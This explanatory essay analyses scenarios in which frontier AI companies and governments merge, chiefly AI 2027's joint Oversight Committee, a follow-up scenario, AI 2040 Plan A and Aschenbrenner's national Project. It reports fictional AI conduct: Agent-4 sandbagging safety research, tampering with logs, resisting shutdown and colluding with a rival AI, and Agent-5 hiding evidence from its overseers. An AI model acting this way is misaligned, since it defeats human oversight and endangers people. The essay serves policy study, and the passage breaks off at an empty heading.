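# The merging of frontier AI companies and governments in scenarios of the transition to AGI

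## What it means for an AI company and a government to merge

Many accounts of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive end with a company and a government that are hard to tell apart. In some, executives and officials sit on a committee that directs the world's most powerful AI system. In others, the state takes over the companies, or the companies take over work the state used to do. These accounts concern the same small group of firms and the same few things those firms hold.

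### The companies and what they hold

A frontier AI company, or laboratory, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a handful of firms can afford to do this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and OpenAI with its partner Microsoft as examples. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

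A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run as many copies of the model as the chips allow. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading model's weights fill about three terabytes, and Chinese spies copy them from the data centres of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in under two hours. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes unreleased weights as high-value targets for countries that lag behind in AI.

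Compute is the chips and data centres that train and run models. It is easier to guard than model weights because hardware cannot be stolen over a network, and it is also easier for a government to find. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's AI compute by August 2027, and the White House has a contingency plan to give it the data centres of its American rivals, which would raise its share to half.

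The Spec is the written document that sets out which goals and rules a company trains its model to follow, and whose orders come first. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey users and developers (the businesses that build products on it) except in specific categories of request that call for refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's ranking of instructions, called the chain of command. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules at the top, but they can change the defaults below them. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb. But the model should generally make fun of a user who asks it to, because the policy against abusive language ranks below his request.

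A Spec describes how a company intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Spec. This gap is central to the plot of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain can write a Spec and train a model on it, but its researchers cannot look inside the model to confirm that the training worked.

Scenario writers care who controls frontier AI because large undertakings have always needed many willing people, and a model running in a big enough data centre might replace many of them. In *AI 2027*, by March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times human speed. Models that can do this for a software company could presumably do it for a tax office or an army, and they would take orders from whoever their Spec puts in charge. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a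 set of five scenarios for policymakers, also warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners. Governments have noticed what these models can do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

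### Four kinds of control

Control of an AI company can usefully be divided into four parts: ownership, custody, release authority and command. A state can hold any one of them without the other three. The Cairo Review argues that the word "nationalization" hides as much as it explains, and that the dispute is over custody, release authority, access and the final right to decide.

Ownership is a claim on profits, usually with voting rights. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel described the holding as passive. It came with no board seat or right to information, and the government promised to vote with the board on most matters. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and regards them as bids for control. That may be the motive, but the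 terms of the Intel shares give the government very little say in what Intel does.

Custody is physical possession of the weights and the data centres. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced that its supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. A working copy of the model was on a government machine, but OpenAI still owned o3, offered it to other customers as it chose, and had written the rules it trained the model to follow.

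Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. The US government used something like it in mid-2026, when it directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a model it neither owned nor hosted. The laboratories disagree about whether the state should have this power permanently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a deployment, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not. The reach of release authority also depends on what counts as a release. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with British government testers before deployment, but it has defined deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing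 about the models OpenBrain uses only internally.

A party has command of a model if the model puts that party's orders first. Suppose a contract required a laboratory to train one version of its model with a Spec that ranked military officers' orders above everything else, including the laboratory's own rules. The company would keep its shares, its data centres and its control over public releases, but the army would have command of that version. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 came close to this. Anthropic was willing to support lawful national-security work but drew red lines at mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the military side held that a supplier should have no such veto.

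The four kinds of control would be harder to separate in a crisis than they are on paper, because one can be used to gain another. Someone with custody of the weights and enough compute can retrain the model to change whose orders it follows. A majority shareholder can appoint managers who will hand over the other kinds of control. In an emergency, custody probably matters most, since it is the only kind that works without anyone else's cooperation.

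### When control becomes fusion

A company and a government have merged when they can no longer refuse each other, so that neither limits the other from outside. A government can have some control over a company without merging with it. This definition classifies some familiar arrangements in unexpected ways.

Ordinary regulation, even when strict, does not merge a company with the government. A regulator can keep a new airliner out of service by refusing to certify it, but the manufacturer can still fight the ruling in court or decline to build a plane that officials want.

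Defence contractors are harder to classify. By law, the firm may decline to bid and the ministry may buy from another supplier, but their freedom to do so in practice depends on how many buyers and sellers there are. A firm that earns nearly all its money from one ministry cannot refuse it for long, and a ministry with only one supplier for something it needs in wartime is not much freer. The Cairo Review predicts that American laboratories will drift toward this position, with private ownership, public dependence, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a market in which contractors with security clearance build systems for government clients and act as intermediaries between those clients and the model makers. Such intermediaries, together with competition among several laboratories, leave both sides some room to refuse.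 Fusion is therefore a matter of degree, and a contractor could gradually fuse with the government without any law or purchase showing when it happened.

A state can own a broadcaster outright and still have little or no fusion with it, provided the minister cannot dismiss the board at will. The board can refuse to drop a programme, and the government can refuse to raise the budget. This would no longer hold if the minister could promptly dismiss the board over something it broadcast.

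A company can merge with a government while staying in private hands if the two form a joint committee to run it. In *AI 2027*, the government expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, on which company leaders and officials manage the company together. Committee members can still argue and vote against one another, which is an internal check. An external check comes from someone outside the governing body, such as a court, a legislature, a rival company, a newspaper or the electorate. Before the committee existed, the company and the government were external checks on each other. Once their leaders have agreed on a plan, the company has little reason to resist it as state overreach, and the officials who might have stopped the company have already approved it. Courts and newspapers can still act as external checks, but only if they learn of the plan.

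### From regulation to total nationalization

Fusion is a different measure from the one that most writers on the subject use, which is how far the state has moved toward taking a company over. The term "soft nationalization" comes from Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI policy. Cheng (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, defined total nationalization in the traditional way: the government takes full ownership and control and turns a private business into a public asset. Soft nationalization covers the many measures by which a government can increase its control over a private company's direction and uses without taking full ownership. The post lists thirteen groups of them. Six measures from the list, running roughly from lightest to heaviest, have these precedents in the United States:

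| Measure | What the state gains | Precedent in Cheng's list |
|---|---|---|
| Officials stationed permanently inside the company | Sight of the work | Resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Prior approval of important customers | A say over who may buy | Arms export licensing |
| Joint management committee | A share in running the company | War Industries Board (First World War) |
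| Government appointment of directors or executives | Choice of the people in charge | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Majority shareholding | Most of the votes | General Motors, 2009 |
| Purchase of the whole company | Full ownership and control | Conrail, 1976 |

Cheng thought full nationalization unlikely. Some of the companies that own frontier laboratories were worth more than a trillion dollars each, their AI work was hard to separate from the rest of their business, and the government could probably get what it wanted for national security with far less trouble. Replying to a reader of *Soft Nationalization*, one of its authors distinguished owning frontier AI from controlling it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government that monopolized the necessary computing power could in effect ban large training runs outside its own project, and so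 get much of the result of nationalization without taking over any company.

The near end of the range is less clear. When the post appeared, readers objected that most American industries face plenty of regulation and nobody calls them nationalized, and an author conceded that the label fits monitoring and oversight badly. The objection is a good one, so it makes sense to reserve "regulation" for general rules that a company can obey while still running itself, and "soft nationalization" for cases where officials begin to direct what a particular company does.

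Public argument tends to focus on nationalization, the far end of the range. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects such calls, opposing political control as well as state ownership. Both positions, like the range itself, concern only the state's control over companies. But a company under the lightest government control could still be impossible for the government to refuse, because ministries run on its models. The Centre for Future Generations describes such an ending, "silicon blackmail", in which a few firms control AI so completely that not even governments can challenge them.

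### What citizens stand to lose

For people outside both organizations, all this matters because of leverage, the ability to make rulers or owners pay a cost for ignoring you. Most leverage comes from being needed. An employer loses money in a strike. A government lives on taxes, which come largely from people's earnings, and it needs soldiers and police officers who will carry out its orders, some of whom will balk at firing on a crowd. Votes can cost a ruler his office, but only if officials count them honestly and the people with guns accept the count, so even the vote leans on cooperation that someone could withhold. (AI that did the work of employees, clerks and soldiers would weaken much of this, which is why the subject comes up in AI scenarios at all.)

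When companies and the state are separate, citizens wronged by one can seek help from the other. A person wronged by a company can go to a court, a regulator or a legislator, while a person wronged by the state may find a newspaper that will print the story or a telephone company that will contest a demand for records. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was a similar refusal. Whatever the company's motives, it created an obstacle for the government that citizens did not have to create themselves.

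The separation between AI companies and governments is an unreliable protection for the public. Companies and governments have often cooperated against the people subject to both, and a firm that resists a ministry may only be protecting its sales. But the separation can protect people even if neither side has good motives, as long as their interests sometimes differ and each can still act on its own.

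An AI company and a government can merge in three main ways. The first is through a joint body, which may be as small as OpenBrain's committee in *AI 2027* or as large as the partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That proposal would eventually fold private developers into a single US-led allied project, and it accepts that the number of leading projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. The second is state control or ownership, in which the government buys the laboratories, merges them, or accumulates contracts and legal powers until their consent no longer matters. In the third, companies take on state work, such as cyber defence, policing or benefit payments, until officials could not govern without them. This can happen one procurement decision at a time, without anyone in government having chosen a merger.

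## The joint oversight committee in AI 2027 and later scenarios

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, gives the most detailed account of a company and a government merging through a joint body. In about a year, the company OpenBrain goes from selling services to the Pentagon to sharing its management with the White House. The scenario was published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He and his co-authors prepared by running about 25 tabletop exercises and taking comments from more than 100 people, and they wrote each period by asking what would happen next. The story has a single timeline until October 2027, when it splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending depending on how the joint committee votes.

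### From customer to co-manager

In AI 2027, the Department of Defense begins hiring OpenBrain directly in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. It uses an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible contract that avoids most of the usual purchasing rules. AI 2027 specifies this form to be concrete, but its authors are not at all confident that a real collaboration would start this way. OpenBrain announces the contract quietly. At this stage the Pentagon is a customer, and either side could end the arrangement.

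In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the White House soon both have reasons to keep working together. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that it keeps in-house, partly because of the dangers and partly because it wants the model for its own research. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, 15 of them in the White House. OpenBrain keeps the executive branch informed because nobody else can still stop the company. AI 2027 considers Congress and the courts too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do so. The White House can also do OpenBrain favours, such as overriding state laws or holding back its competitors.

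In February someone in the cabinet suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. A staffer writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. His advisers, including technology industry leaders, warn him that nationalization could ruin a valuable company, and he settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. Then China steals Agent-2, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team.

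By May the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to have a security clearance within two months. Most employees get theirs quickly. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or their access, the last group because they might talk to outsiders. Losing them does the company little harm, since AI now does so much of the work. But a clause meant to stop Chinese spies has also removed the insiders most likely to warn the public. In July the trailing American companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President is already on OpenBrain's side.

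The crisis starts with Agent-4, a model better at AI research than any human. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those in the Spec. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been holding back on purpose. Tools that roughly read its internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and AI takeover. Although none of this is proof, the safety team circulates a memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's leaders hesitate because the leading Chinese project is only two months behind.

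In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety researchers, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Even before the leak, the White House feared the model and worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful and might have aims that differed from those of the United States. So it amends the existing contract to create the Oversight Committee, without passing a new law or taking shares in the company. Several government employees sit on the committee with OpenBrain's leaders.

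The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after intense protests by employees. This is the only time in the story when workers make the government retreat, and it seems slightly inconsistent with the rest of the plot. By June most of the humans at OpenBrain could no longer contribute usefully, so a strike should not have worried officials. Perhaps the protesters included the few researchers whose work still mattered, or perhaps officials feared another leak. The CEO stays, and the government tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and now has the oversight it needed.

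### The vote on Agent-4

The committee's first big decision is whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. The worried researchers want to stop, arguing that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up America's lead unless the government bombed the Chinese project or secured a last-minute treaty. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and better monitoring.

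In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure it never appears. The committee, delighted with the results, gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy, and within months senior officials can hardly work without it. In 2030 an AI that inherited these goals kills almost everyone. The government seats on the committee are of little use because the officials depend on OpenBrain for their evidence and fear China as much as the executives do.

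In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. AI 2027 attributes this to the members' fears and to immense public pressure, which would not have existed without the leak. The committee leaves Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory that hundreds of thousands of copies use to coordinate, so they have to message each other in English. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who put the same questions to isolated copies and catch them in contradictory lies. This convinces the company's leaders to turn Agent-4 off. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so people can check what it is thinking.

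### How the rivals join the committee

OpenBrain loses most of its lead because of the slowdown. To protect what is left, the President negotiates with the heads of the other American AI companies. They want to keep their power and rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than the company itself does, but they agree to support what the scenario calls a form of soft nationalization. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry for national defence, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI compute, as the White House had planned. The United States has about 70 percent in all, but the rest of its share is in small clusters, is used for critical work or is otherwise too hard to bring together.

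The deal depends on the executives' consent. They could have tied it up in court or held out for enormous payments, but they accept token payments, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged company. The scenario had already suggested, when the White House first drew up this plan in August, that the government might overcome the CEOs' opposition by including them.

In July, OpenBrain's rivals had a commercial reason to call for its regulation and the expertise to explain what was wrong with it. By the end of November, they run the company. They still distrust one another and the President, and the committee's rules come from that distrust, but they now argue in private, where the public can't hear their criticism.

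The committee must first settle whose orders the AI obeys. OpenBrain's Spec is vague but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. Some members have begun to fantasize about taking over the world, and AI 2027 gives each side a respectable excuse for doing so. Executives can say that the President will soon demand AIs loyal to him personally, while the President can say that nobody voted for the CEO. Some members also consider giving the AIs hidden loyalties to a small group, but nobody dares, partly for fear of betrayal and partly because researchers can now read the models' reasoning.

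The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts these rules:

- The full committee must sign off on any change to the Spec.
- An order that the committee has formally approved ranks above an order from any individual project leader, and a project leader's order ranks above one from anyone else in the project.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
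- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's interactions with the models, except those of consumers, who don't yet have access to the strongest ones.

The open logs are meant to keep any member from getting superintelligent help in plotting against the others. Together with the ranking of orders, they put the committee as a whole in command of the AIs. But the rules protect the members only from each other. Congress cannot read the logs, and no court or voter has a say over the Spec. The members ask themselves whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself becoming too power-hungry, but they mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing things to do.

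The President also seems to be more than an ordinary member of the committee, since he oversees the new leadership structure. In February 2028 a later model, Safer-3, lays out three strategies toward China: hold back, race for a crushing advantage or make a deal. The President chooses the race after consulting his advisers and the committee, so the committee only advises on one of the largest decisions in the story, even though it formally commands the AIs.

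The merged project also controls which models the public can use. In May 2028 the President announces that superhuman AI exists, and the project releases a smaller version of its latest model, Safer-4. The released model has undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment around AI.

### The 2028 election

An election is the obvious test of such a committee, because some of its members run the government and want to stay in power. In AI 2027, the Vice President is a candidate, and not all of the committee's members support him. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but its logs are open, so no member can get campaign advice from it in secret and the members have to argue about whether to use it that way.

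Some members say the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, since this would help the people as well as the government. Others reply that the same argument applies to the other candidates. The committee gives both major parties the same access. AI 2027 attributes this to some members' idealism and an implicit threat of whistleblowing by others. The members expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if they learned that the committee was choosing the next president.

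By September the committee includes many of the President's allies and few supporters of the opposition, but enough members still vote to keep the election fair. If one candidate can have the AI write speeches, so can the other. The opposition candidate can also get the same advice the President gets on handling crises and adopting popular policies, which makes it harder for the President to take credit for the ideas.

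At town halls, people ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He mentions a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent says Congress should control the AI, not an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be much too slow, and this mostly satisfies the public. He trailed badly in March, but a treaty with China over the summer puts him five points ahead, and he wins the election easily.

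AI 2027 calls this election mostly fair, and the campaign advice was fair, since the committee gave the campaigns equal access to the tool. But the incumbents still decided what the public knew. Voters had spent the months before the election talking to a model with secret instructions to make them feel better about AI, in a year when AI was the main issue and the Vice President had to defend his administration's record on it. Voters who wanted to punish the people in charge of the AIs could not have found out who most of them were.

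After the election, the government depends less on its citizens. Within a few years, AIs and robots will do almost everything, and nearly all public revenue will come from taxing the AI companies or perhaps nationalizing them. AI 2027 compares the government's position to that of a poor country with huge oil fields. Most people live well on a basic income, but however rich they become, they remain below the few people who control the AIs.

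### Why the committee might give up power, or keep it

An appendix on power grabs explains how the members could use their position. The simplest route is a military coup, because once drones and robots are stronger than human soldiers, whoever commands them no longer needs soldiers who are willing to fight. The political route is slower. A leader could replace subordinates with loyal AIs, get brilliant strategic advice while denying it to rivals, and end up running something that still looks like a democracy. A president might not need to hide the power grab, since he could claim command of military AIs as commander-in-chief. Afterwards he could replace his supporters, because he would no longer need them.

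AI 2027 doesn't describe this as inevitable. Developers could train AIs to obey the law and, in a real constitutional crisis, to follow their best reading of it or stay out. AI 2027 also recommends clear public principles for how AIs choose the advice they give, wide sharing of some capabilities, and monitoring by many people whenever someone uses the most powerful ones. The committee's open logs allow such monitoring on a small scale, by the members and their staff.

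Another appendix, "So who rules the future?", considers what happens to the committee after 2028. It argues that a body cannot hold overwhelming force indefinitely while leaving democratic politics mostly alone. People would eventually realize how much power the committee has and demand it back, and the committee would have to give up that power or end democracy.

In the hopeful path in AI 2027, the committee divides. Some members may prefer a world in which many people share power, and they can tell the press or Congress if others plot against democracy. Congress could do little against AIs that all worked for the plotters. But if the committee is divided, neither faction can use the AIs alone, and Congress regains real influence. Members who don't want to defend the less democratic side in public may then agree to share control with Congress. AI 2027 counts this as progress even if it goes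 no further, because a larger group is more likely to include some who care about people outside it. It could go further if some members of Congress managed to delay a power grab until the next election.

On the dark path, the ambitious members purge the others, overrule them or placate them with small concessions. They may also fear what a superintelligent investigator would find if anyone could hire one, since powerful people have often broken the law on their way up. Keeping power would also be unusually easy, since the AI might offer them a plan with no violence and almost no risk of failure, perhaps one that even looked democratic.

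AI 2027 considers both futures plausible. It says the struggle would most likely have been over in 2028, and that by 2030 the committee's members would know whether their hold on power was secure, even if nobody else did. The hopeful path therefore needs a dissenter on the committee at the right moment, a Congress that can still act on what it hears, and a public that can find out how much power the committee has. The committee could keep the public from finding out by letting people use only AIs that hide this, which AI 2027 would count as subverting democracy. The secret instructions given to the public version of Safer-4 are already a step in that direction.

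AI 2027 calls its scenario a forecast and says in two appendices that it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending. The race ending was written first, because it seemed most plausible. The slowdown ending was then written from the same branching point, by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. AI 2027 considers voting to slow down better than voting to race, but it describes the slowdown ending as muddling through, with a good deal of luck and with "virtuous people winning power struggles." The committee behaves fairly well because this ending was written to find a path on which things turned out well, so the committee's conduct is weak evidence about how a real one would behave. AI 2027 adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, or even for the race ending with an AI that turns out to be safe.

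### Three rival companies

The committee in *AI 2027* might result from the assumption that OpenBrain has no close American competitor. In a follow-up scenario from 2026, two other American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain. The government is somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, and Agent-4 fights back when it expects to be shut down. The follow-up's writer worked with the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland helped choose the events.

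At first the government treats the three companies alike. The White House places military and intelligence personnel on each company's security team. Then a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check while updating a hospital network's software, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. The White House sends more federal staff to oversight positions in all three companies, and Congress passes a law requiring them to give the Department of Energy copies of their most advanced models' weights for national-security tests. The companies still decide what to release and what rules their models follow.

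Competition is useful when the Agent-4 memo leaks. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment under the Department of Energy's supervision. The department publishes a redacted report and gives the full one to the White House and selected congressional committees. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs. But the President decides that it is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down, which is easier to do when another American company has a model almost as good.

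The competition ends within weeks. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October. In November, after US intelligence finds that China has pulled ahead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to make every decision that matters to national security, which would include most decisions about releasing a frontier model. The United States also offers its closest allies seats, with votes limited to a few high-stakes matters, including anything that might give America a decisive advantage in a war.

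It is less clear who commands Elara-3. When Agent-4 and its Chinese partner AI secretly offer to split the resources of space, Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House. The White House accepts the deal and keeps part of it secret from everyone outside the highest levels of the US government, although the allies' votes were surely supposed to cover a decision this important.

Having three competitors thus delays the joint committee by about a month. So small a difference may reflect how governments behave in a race, since fear of China pushes toward pooling compute however many companies there are. But the two scenarios are not independent evidence, because they come from the same circle of people and the second borrows freely from the first. The second scenario's writer was surprised by how closely its ending resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and could not tell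 whether the resemblance reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes what the group thinks should happen instead: the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Four of the plan's six named authors also wrote *AI 2027*, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the changes should take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

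Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan starts with control of AI chips. The two governments tell the few companies that design and make these chips to sell only to licensed customers. They also trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to registered data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing. Neither government has to trust the other, because neither could hide enough chips to win a race quickly.

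Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others go on training and selling models, and no joint committee runs the companies. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable the models may be and raise it at the same rate in both countries. The companies decide what to release below that ceiling. Each country regulates its own companies, and there is no global regulator.

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Kokotajlo set out four principles behind the plan:

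- Buy time by avoiding a sudden explosion of AI progress.
- Make AI research totally transparent.
- Spread AI widely, and let other companies and countries catch up.
- Keep the deal reversible, so that if it collapses, the data centres built under it are destroyed and nobody can race faster than before.

The middle two are Plan A's response to the committee in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said it would be terrible for a few CEOs, or perhaps one president, to control armies of AI geniuses. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President closes five companies to strengthen one. Under Plan A, the weaker companies catch up, and by the mid-2030s AI is an ordinary product with many competing sellers. Customers' conversations stay private, but companies publish how they train their models and the exact values they give them. Outsiders could then see whose orders a model is supposed to follow, which only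 insiders could see in *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo also argued that Americans should want this even if they trust their own government. He said that a president cannot use nuclear weapons to make himself dictator, because threatening to bomb his own cities would be absurd, but that superintelligence would work very well in domestic politics.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total transparency with publishing only redacted research, keeping algorithms secret, and banning large-scale AI research. Total transparency allows new training runs and a well-informed public debate about safety. But it also lets hostile states see the algorithms, so a secret project could use every published advance. The plan accepts this risk, presumably on the assumption that such a project would have too few chips to keep up.

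Critics have objected more to the politics than to the engineering. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that the project never considers the simplest option, a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike those companies, and that candidates competing to sound toughest will end up promising a takeover. The reader also doubted that a government that really believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. This seems to me to describe the temptation correctly, and it fits the earlier scenarios, in both of which the President consolidates the industry as soon as he is frightened enough.

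Another critic of *AI 2040* pointed out that the two governments have no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying each other's data centres, and asked whether the plan was to have regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis. A third worry is that the same inspections could serve a police state. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a defender of the plan conceded that the two governments could start with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version. The reply to this worry was that every other plan has the same problem, and that Plan A at least leaves more companies in more countries with frontier AI and lets the public see more.

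That is a fair reply, but it doesn't restore the leverage people get from being needed. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a citizens' dividend paid from the growth AI creates. They are rich and can see what the companies are doing, but they can't strike, and the state no longer needs taxes on their wages. Their power depends on their votes and on companies and governments still having reasons to expose each other.

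Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Presidents still decide day-to-day policy, but an AI can refuse to help with a coup. The final safeguard against a dictator is therefore an AI that nobody can overrule on such matters, and it is only as reliable as the alignment research behind it. In a comment on *AI 2040*, a contributor to the scenario defended leaving the hardest questions to the AIs at that stage, but agreed that it may be very difficult to make them philosophically competent enough.

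Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at only 5 to 20 percent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he told Rodriguez and Cox that every alternative is worse.

There may already be little time left to set up a joint oversight committee. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

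In Plan A, a president makes the decisive choice in 2028 or 2029, and Alexander estimates that preparing the equipment to monitor data centres would take one or two years. If that work began only after the choice, AI could be doing all of its own research before the monitors were in place. A frightened White House would then have to rely on what it already had, which in *AI 2027* was a defence contract it could amend.

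## Merging the laboratories into one national project

In *AI 2027*, the President merges OpenBrain's rivals into it late, during a crisis. An older idea is to merge the laboratories on purpose, in a national effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The best-known version of this idea is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the decade ahead that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He meant this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought the alternatives were worse.

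### Aschenbrenner's Project

Aschenbrenner expected officials to neglect AI and then act all at once, as they did with COVID in the spring of 2020. At the start of that March, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected the sudden action on AI to come after scientists and executives had agreed that AGI was close and a model had done something frightening, such as helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories might also prompt it. He didn't expect the government to respond well. After Einstein's letter of 1939 warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full effort began only in December 1941.

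In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the companies then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), which he compared to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He thought literal nationalization was possible but expected a joint venture between the laboratories, the large cloud-computing companies and the government, perhaps under defence contracts like Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. He pointed out that even this arrangement would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

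The government would take command. Aschenbrenner thought that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the state, and he trusted the Constitution, the courts and the habits of military officers more than any safeguard a start-up had invented. He wrote that the laboratories' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

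Aschenbrenner also suggested some new safeguards. The Senate could confirm the Project's senior officials, because Congress and even the Vice President had known nothing about the Manhattan Project. Democratic allies could join under something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use atomic weapons without each other's consent. He gave these suggestions only a few lines and admitted that almost nobody had worked out what the chain of command should be.

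Aschenbrenner's trust in officers who refuse illegal orders is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. In a footnote, he explained that a chief executive could seize power without employees' help, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. He also expected AI to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s and to run much of the military. Officers can stop an illegal order by refusing it only while they are needed to carry it out, so the automation that makes a private laboratory dangerous would also weaken the safeguard he relied on most.

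### How his forecasts have fared

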